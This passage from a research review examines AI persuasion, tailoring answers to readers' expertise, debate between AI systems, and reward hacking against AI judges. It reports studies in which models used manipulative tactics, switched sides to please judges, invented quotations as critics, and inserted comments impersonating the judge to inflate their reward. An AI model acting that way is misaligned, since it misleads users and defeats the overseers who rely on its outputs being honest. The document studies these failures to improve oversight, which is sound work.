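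The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the prompt included an instruction to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. The table shows how the outcomes differed.

| Topic | Model compared with cards | Effect of asking for manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed opinions and petition-signing more | No significant difference |
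| Finance | Both versions changed opinions and investment choices more | Strengthened more people's existing opinions, but did not significantly affect the other outcomes |
| Health | The version told to manipulate led more people to switch sides, while the other strengthened fewer people's existing opinions | Led more people to switch sides |

On policy topics, the model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses without a measurable gain in persuasion. The instruction affected some outcomes in finance and health, but without a count of the tactics in those conversations, it isn't clear that the tactics were responsible.

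People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't compare a model that had information about participants with one that had none, and they leave highly personalized techniques to future work. Their results therefore provide only indirect evidence about tailoring.

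### Adaptation that people can't see

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested hidden tailoring. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of them, the model received the measurements at every turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The participants did not learn about this until halfway through the session.

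Before participants knew about the adaptation, they rated the adapting chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the other version. Across the whole session, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it was adapting. They moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the adapting version and 26% of conversations with the other.

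The effects are large, but the sample was small, and Wei and colleagues removed both the measurements and the instructions from the non-adapting version. The instructions may have changed how the model argued, whatever the measurements showed. In an earlier check, judges saw adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and the instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the data. So the data affected the replies, but nobody tested whether accurate data persuaded people better than false data would have. Giving the model another participant's heart rate would test that, much as Caffier and colleagues used appeals written for the wrong person.

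The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in about 68% of its replies, compared with 92% for the other version. People may have responded to its more assertive style, whether or not that style suited their state at that moment.

After the participants learned about the sensing, the adapting chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Its effect on opinions didn't clearly change, although the experiment was too small to rule out a change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Disclosure greatly reduced a chatbot's influence in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, but there the interface labelled each tactic as it appeared. A general notice that an assistant adapts to its readers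 may not protect them if they can't see what it changed.

### The missing evidence on expertise

These experiments varied demographics, opinions, personal background or bodily signals. Salvi and colleagues included education, but only as one of six facts, and a degree in history doesn't help anyone check a claim about ibuprofen. A person's age or politics may affect which arguments appeal to them, but their expertise also determines which false claims they would notice. The small benefit from personalization in political conversations is therefore a poor guide to what a system could gain by knowing a reader's expertise.

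*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception* (Yeo, Jin et al., 2026) found that the effects of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's knowledge of the topic and their involvement in it. Some participants found the overall story plausible even though they distrusted particular details, so an expert who catches one false detail may still accept the conclusion. Because the study didn't tailor arguments to participants' knowledge, it doesn't show whether rewriting a deceptive argument for novices would make them more likely to believe it.

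Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with correct answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 of them and then discussed five with an adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Across four experiments, advisers arguing for the right answer had an advantage only when participants were already very confident. Otherwise, participants showed little ability to tell correct arguments from wrong ones.

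However, confidence isn't the same as expertise. In a preliminary test of the questions, students were 64% confident on average but only 47% accurate, slightly worse than guessing.

Jones and colleagues also found that people needed feedback to learn which assistants to trust. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had been consistently right later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistants persuaded participants 48% of the time. Experts can sometimes get this feedback by checking an answer themselves, but lay raters usually need someone else to check it.

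Researchers could combine parts of these designs to test the effect of tailoring to expertise directly. They could give participants a short test on drug interactions, then have an assistant argue for correct and wrong answers to questions such as whether someone on lisinopril can take ibuprofen. The assistant would receive a participant's real score, a false score, or no score. Low scorers might accept more wrong answers, but no more correct ones, when the assistant had their real scores than when it had none. If that increase disappeared when the assistant received false high scores, it would be strong evidence that the assistant was exploiting what those participants couldn't check.

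## Testing tailoring in debates between AI systems

In most persuasion experiments, people hear from only one AI system, so nobody supplies what it leaves out. In a debate, the opposing system can supply it.

### When an opponent can undo tailoring

A debater might know that office managers won't notice a missing diuretic warning, but leaving it out achieves little if the other debater mentions it. In principle, an opponent can therefore make tailoring harmless, because the judge hears the relevant facts from one side or the other, even if each side chooses words and examples that suit the judge.

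For this to work, the opponent has to find the problem, and the judge has to recognise that the reply is right. Suppose the opponent finds 90% of misleading omissions and the judge accepts 80% of the corrections. The debate then repairs 72% of the omissions. If the judge can't check the corrections and accepts only 30% of them, the figure drops to 27%, even though the opponent still finds 90% of the omissions.

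A layperson can easily end up in that position. The first debater might answer that doctors often see patients take ibuprofen with lisinopril and that kidney failure is rare. The office manager has then heard two confident statements about kidneys, can't tell which matters more, and may choose based on the debaters' tone.

An opponent also gives the evaluator little protection when both debaters tailor their arguments to the same weakness. If office managers distrust anyone who admits uncertainty, the debater arguing for caution has a reason to drop "usually reversible", and the one arguing for ibuprofen has a reason to drop "for most patients". Neither gains by pointing out that the other sounds too sure. Two copies of the same model may also share a gap in knowledge, in which case neither will mention diuretics.

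If debaters can choose their own sides, both may pick the one the judge already favours, which leaves nobody to oppose it.

### Debaters that know what the judge believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models choose sides in this way. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked the model which side it would defend. For example, if a model put professional duty above revenge, they might describe a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

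All four models often switched to the side the judge would favour when they had a description of the judge, but rarely switched without one. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected to argue alone. The prompt told the models that their goal was to win, so choosing the easier side was a sensible way to follow instructions. The experiment shows that models can use a description of a judge, but not that they would do so unprompted.

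It also can't show whether the strategy works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective. With this judge, models were more persuasive when they argued for their own original view. The researchers see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, regardless of who argued for it. If the judge shared the debaters' views on most questions, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, whether or not honesty helped them.

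Rahman and colleagues used questions with known answers. Their 68 human judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then heard from two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, and decided again. The AI systems had no information about the judges' beliefs.

| Judges | Debate: correct before → after | Consultancy: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
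| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges who began with the right answer and then heard a lone consultant argue against it kept that answer only 49% of the time. Overall, judges agreed with about 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. The difference between these rates, called discrimination, was 0.21. In the debates, the right side won 70.1% of the time and the wrong side 29.9%, for a discrimination of 0.40.

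Consultancy also made the judges' confidence less reliable. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges who always answered "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than they did after consultancy.

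However, the comparison somewhat favours debate. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges may have gained more than the others from any kind of discussion.

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues used AI judges with personas based on the human participants, including their politics, education and beliefs about the pandemic. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge tested, by as much as 19 percentage points for a small Qwen model without a persona.

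These results show no sign that knowing the judge helped the wrong side more than the right one. But if each condition covered 448 debates, as in the human study, the 1.2-point difference would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so a modest harm is still possible.

The AI judges were also poor substitutes for the people they imitated. With personas, they gave the same verdict as the human judges in 66% of debates. Judges with these accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas therefore reproduced few of the human judges' errors, which are what a tailored argument would exploit.

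Both experiments varied what judges believed more than what they knew, so they provide little evidence about tailoring to expertise. An opponent may find it easier to challenge an openly stated belief than to explain a subject from scratch in three short turns.

### Hiding the judge from the debaters

An evaluator can limit tailoring by giving debaters no information about the judge. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly, at least with AI judges. Withholding this information also removes the judge descriptions that led models to switch sides in the 2025 experiment.

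Debaters can learn about a judge from the judge's questions, even when the judge's profile is hidden. For example, an office manager who asks "What's an ACE inhibitor?" reveals a lack of medical training to both debaters. Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues could question the debaters in every round, so the "hidden" personas may have been partly visible, which could have narrowed the gap between the two conditions.

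Evaluators may lose little if they can't ask questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that letting judges ask questions was no improvement on ordinary debate, whether the judges were human or AI. A preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect on accuracy. These results concern accuracy on reading, coding and similar tasks, however, and a layperson who doesn't know a key term may still need to ask about it.

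Debaters that know nothing about the judge might write arguments that a pharmacist can follow but an office manager can't. To prevent this, the evaluator can tell both debaters to write for an adult without medical training, whoever the judge will be. The evaluator can then show some of the same debates to pharmacists. If pharmacists usually choose the right side and office managers don't, plain wording alone was not enough to help office managers judge as well as pharmacists.

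Researchers can test whether information about the judge is dangerous by comparing debates in which neither debater, both debaters, or only one receives it. Suppose that telling only the wrong side that the judge is a layperson raises its win rate by 15 points, while telling only the right side raises its win rate by 5. The information then helps deception more than explanation. If telling both sides returns the wrong side's win rate to what it was when neither side was told, the opponent is cancelling out the tailoring. An experiment that always informs both sides can't separate these effects.

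### Judges who lack information or skill

Early experiments on debate mostly studied judges who lacked information rather than expertise. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on questions about texts that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the passages the judges needed.

Kenton and colleagues extended this work to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. Because consultancy is a weak baseline, the researchers also compared debate with having the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all when everyone saw the same material.

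The kind of gap may explain the difference. In the article tasks, a tool showed whether each quotation was genuine, so the judge could check an important part of a reply without understanding the subject. No such tool can confirm that a step in a mathematical argument is valid. The ibuprofen question falls in between, because an office manager can check that the label mentions diuretics but may not know how serious the warning is.

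Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. With a lone consultant, the judge was equally convinced whether that choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. An opponent can therefore help the judge when a system is mistaken, as well as when it is trying to win.

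Researchers tried to create a real gap in expertise by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about code. In two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, five people tried to work out which of two outputs a program would produce. The researchers stopped mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy problems. On harder problems, the systems made too many mistakes on both sides. A lay judge who sees through a clumsy argument might still believe a skilful one, so a test of debate needs a debater that can argue well for the wrong answer.

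In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

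Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, some of its gain may only have brought people back to that level. With roughly 90 people in that group, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the final scores could also be due to chance. Debate probably corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make these laypeople reliable judges.

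Results for AI judges varied much more. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

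Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger AI judges probably knew most of the relevant facts already, so they had little to gain. The small models may have lacked the skill to evaluate the arguments. The judges with false beliefs also had partly conflicting instructions, since they had to stay in character but change their minds if they heard good enough reasons.

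### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues give the clearest account of when an opponent helps. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes and defends an answer to a coding or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. They compared this with having the proposer argue alone for its chosen answer.

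The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages how well the judge identified correct answers and wrong answers. It also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the answer instead of relying on what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts the judge checked: without → with a critic |
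|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, summarising the critic's opinion as testimony. Because these two conditions always held or failed together, we can't tell from five pairings whether one matters more. The size of the benefit also depended on the prompt. A simpler one halved the first pairing's gain to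 7.3 points.

Where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. On the coding problems, a second independent proposer didn't provide the same benefit, so the improvement came from the criticism and not just from more text. Further rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the opening statements.

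The judges who benefited scored within about three points of the critic. This is encouraging if the critic aims for accuracy, as it did here, because the judge gains most of the critic's ability. It would be worrying if the critic aimed to please the judge, because it might then agree with a proposer who said ibuprofen was safe when the judge already expected that. The judge would then have two AI systems endorsing the same mistake.

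An office manager can't rework a pharmacological argument the way an AI judge can rerun a program's logic, but a critic can still give them something to check. For example, the critic could say that "the label warns about patients on diuretics, and her water tablet is a diuretic," both of which a layperson can look up. If the critic says only that "the proposer underestimates the renal risk," the office manager just has another opinion to weigh.

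### Rhetoric in front of an opponent

Rhetoric can sway judges even when they hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, they had altered one side's arguments to exploit a common weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer answers or technical-sounding language. Both sides drew on the same story, and the altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

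On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four kinds of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The estimate for jargon was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8, so the experiment is too small to establish whether jargon alone moves verdicts.

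The average effect may not represent ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one AI judge in the intended direction and of none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent couldn't respond to the alteration by, for example, pointing out a fallacy or translating the jargon. The result shows that hearing two sides doesn't protect judges from rhetoric, but it doesn't show how well an opponent could counter it.

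Noticing the alteration may help people resist it. Only 30% of participants identified which side had the altered arguments. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. People who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. These are only correlations, and careful readers might be more likely both to notice rhetoric and to solve the mysteries. Still, it may help to ask judges to name the evidence that decided the matter.

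Speaking order appeared to have an even larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. In the 2025 experiment with an AI judge, the second speaker usually had the advantage. Evaluators should run each debate in both orders, because they can't assume which position will help.

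These alterations were not tailored to individual judges, and only one side used them. If both sides used the same technique, the effects might cancel out, but judges could still become less accurate if rhetoric replaced evidence. Another version of the experiment could alter both sides' arguments and test whether judges make more mistakes than they do with two plain arguments.

### When judges make the same mistake every time

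A judge's random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with by asking several times or asking several people. Systematic mistakes are harder because the judge gives the same wrong answer each time. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins approval through these mistakes rather than by being correct.

In a post for UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, considers how a debate might remain safe despite them. Irving assumes that judges make systematic mistakes on only a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If H(x) is the human judge's answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is:

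Probability that H(x) is wrong ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ

One debater, Alice, then argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of all the questions. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds under any set of mistakes of that size.

Suppose Alice claims that the 75-year-old mother can safely take ibuprofen for a week, and her whole argument depends on an office manager's answer to "Does a water tablet make any difference?" Bob would overrule that answer, and Alice would lose. To win, she would need an argument that didn't depend on any small set of judgements that the office manager might get wrong.

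Irving's main worry is about μ. Office managers might be wrong on only 1% of the health questions people ordinarily ask. But if questions about diuretics and painkillers make up less than 1% of those, they could be wrong on all of them. Skilled debaters may steer the discussion towards those questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates. A debater that knows its judge's expertise could find these weak points faster.

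The evaluator can see which questions trained debaters put to judges, and could measure the error rate on those. A commenter on Irving's post objects that ε is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replies that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. For the ibuprofen debates, an evaluator could collect the points on which office managers based their decisions and have pharmacists check them.

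The same commenter points out that Bob may have too much power. If all the judgements that bear on a narrow question fit within the small share that Bob can overrule, Alice could not win even with a true claim. Irving suggests raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but concedes that this sets the limit by what is practical rather than what is safe.

Irving's proposal is theoretical, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues and others don't test it. But they make its premise plausible, because the judges tended to err in predictable directions.

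### Whether juries help

If judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, a jury is more accurate than a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time. With three judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But when each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen if a well-tailored wrong argument exploits a weakness they share, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and adding more judges with the same weakness makes a wrong verdict even more likely.

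Carro and colleagues found some support for this pattern when they combined human verdicts in their 2026 study. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, a gain of almost 20 points. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individual judges in the same data went from about 47% to 61%, and voting lowered the starting score and slightly raised the final one. Discussion among the judges afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

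Confidence was a useful signal in these data. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. An evaluator who counted only confident verdicts would need another way to decide most cases.

Carro and colleagues found that expanding juries of AI judges from three members to seven did not make them significantly more accurate. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 50.9% before discussion and 48.1% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on these juries were more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In mixed juries that drew on five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones (11.1% against 27.8%). The mixed juries also had varied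 personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas account for the better results.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper judging system, Jev, with language models at marking answers against set criteria. Of 83 answers that Jev had confidently marked wrongly, a jury of three leading language models gave the same wrong verdict on 82. No jury was reliably more accurate than its best single member on any of the collections tested. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, since all four systems disagreed with it. Even so, a jury of AI judges can agree unanimously without providing much independent evidence.

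A jury that evaluates tailored arguments probably benefits most from judges who know different things. Three office managers of different ages and politics may all miss the diuretic warning. If the verdict depends on a simple majority vote, replacing one of them with a pharmacist only partly solves the problem. Suppose a tailored argument leaves each office manager with a 40% chance of being right and the pharmacist with a 90% chance. If they decide independently, the majority will be right only 59% of the time, because the office managers can outvote the pharmacist. An evaluator who puts an expert on a jury should therefore investigate when that expert dissents, even if everyone else agrees.

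## Checking and changing what training rewards

A judge who misses a diuretic warning gives one bad verdict, but when that judge's verdicts train the assistant, the same weakness can affect what it tells thousands of later readers.

### How approval turns into tailoring

Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, whatever the judge's reason for preferring them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant starts by including a warning about diuretics in half its answers about ibuprofen. Office managers approve 70% of the answers with the warning and 80% of those without it, which sound more reassuring. Pharmacists approve 90% with the warning and 40% without it. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of including the warning by the ratio of those two approval rates. After 20 rounds, the assistant would include it in about 6% of its answers to office managers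 and practically all its answers to pharmacists, even though nobody had told it to treat them differently.

If the prompts gave no hint about who the reader was and half the judges were pharmacists, answers with the warning would average 80% approval and answers without it 60%, so everyone would get the warning.

Judges are only one source of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three families of open models. The largest single increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On one test, SmolLM3's sycophancy rate rose from 24.5% to 53.4% at that stage, although the raw model had an even higher rate before any of this training. A developer who finds tailoring in a finished assistant should therefore compare versions saved before and after each stage.

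### Tracking approval and correctness separately

The basic check is to keep some questions with known answers, or a stronger judge, out of training and use them only for measurement. The developer periodically compares how often the training judge approves the model's answers with how often those answers are right. If approval rises while correctness stays flat or falls, the model is learning to persuade the judge.

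The developer also needs to know whether the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination measures this, and some researchers use a related figure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers the judge rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

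The table uses invented figures for 100 answers at two points in training. At both points, 60 of the answers are correct.

| Point in training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Discrimination | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Late | 57 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 89% | 0.15 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the approval column would think training had gone well. MCC, unlike discrimination, also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so it helps to publish the counts with it.

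### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this check at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the ratings. Kenton's 2024 experiments tested debate without training the debaters. This time the researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems, and used known answers only to measure the results.

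The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The solver began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. For each solution, the researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge and used the share in the solver's favour as the reward.

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

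In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge's MCC then held steady for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the true answers.

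The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

Accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. This is the more useful result because a developer who has no known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment. Some of this stability may come from slower training, however, since the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver.

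Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than real skill does. When reward came from an AI judge, the model's reward on new problems stayed closer to its reward on the training problems than when reward was based on the true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills apply more narrowly. If so, a habit of sounding reassuring, learned on a few questions about ibuprofen, could carry over to questions about other drugs.

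In the debates, the solver was prompted to write for a judge that might be less capable and would rely entirely on the solver's explanation. The solver faced only one judge, so the experiment can't show whether it would have treated a stronger one differently.

### What the critics learned

The critic exists only to improve the reward. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie.

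It did learn to argue that way. One version of its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned more reward by objecting. The reward also overrode an instruction telling the solver to give wrong answers, and training still brought the solver to about the same peak accuracy as before.

Without a limit on length, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured long objections. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In 50 words, a critic can tell an office manager that a water tablet is a diuretic and that the label warns about diuretics, but it may not have room to explain why "most people are fine" doesn't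 settle the matter for a 75-year-old.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The solver trained without a critic fooled this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so training against lay judges may need longer exchanges than training against experts.

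The arguments themselves were poor, though. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed the critic. The solver replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. A debate can evidently improve the solver's first answer even when the rest of the exchange is unfit to show to a lay reader.

A critic that can recognise an error may also struggle to convince the judge of it. The researchers used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

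According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a similar design. They trained a Qwen3 model to debate maths problems before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. Their problems were easier, their model could already solve most of them, and they restricted its private reasoning. Because the two studies used different models, problems and training methods, comparing them can't show why one judge held up better. But both teams found that critics will exploit a judge if they can.

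### When other judges share the blind spot

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how far approval can diverge from correctness. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school maths questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. The same model then judged each proposed answer, seeing the question but not the known answer, which Zhou kept for the check. Training favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected.

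After two rounds, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the known answers, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's approval was not inflated. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

The new mistakes also fooled judges that had taken no part in training. The table shows how many of the model's wrong answers each judge accepted.

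| Judge | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The wrong answers that got through after training were neatly structured and shorter on average than before, but they contained arithmetic errors. A developer who looked only for length or emphatic language would have missed them.

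These figures come from a deliberately weakened model. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right can't inflate its approval much. When the model could reason and started out 84% accurate, approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points after training. The risk of inflated approval is greatest on the questions an assistant finds hardest, which are also the ones where a lay judge most needs help.

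Zhou found that changing the order of the judge's work was an effective remedy. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer with the proposed one in view, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one. In a related test, the judge solved each question without seeing the proposed answer and approved only a match. This method approved none of roughly 380 wrong answers when used as the training reward.

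Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B got 93% of these questions right on its own. On coding problems, answering first made a smaller judge's approval even less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A pharmacist could benefit from writing down a view on ibuprofen and lisinopril before reading the assistant's answer, but an office manager would only be guessing.

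### When the reference judge is fooled too

Many tasks have no known answers, so developers may have to use a stronger judge as the reference. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest this for future work. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail.

Three small models were trained to respond to general requests, such as writing an essay. The training judges were also small models, trained to predict the 0-to-9 scores that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses. The stronger model then served as the reference judge. The training judges and the reference judge received the same input, the request and the response.

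When the training judges gave a score directly, the models eventually earned almost perfect scores in training while their scores from the reference judge fell, so the check revealed the problem. Other training judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. With these judges, both scores rose, which looks like success.

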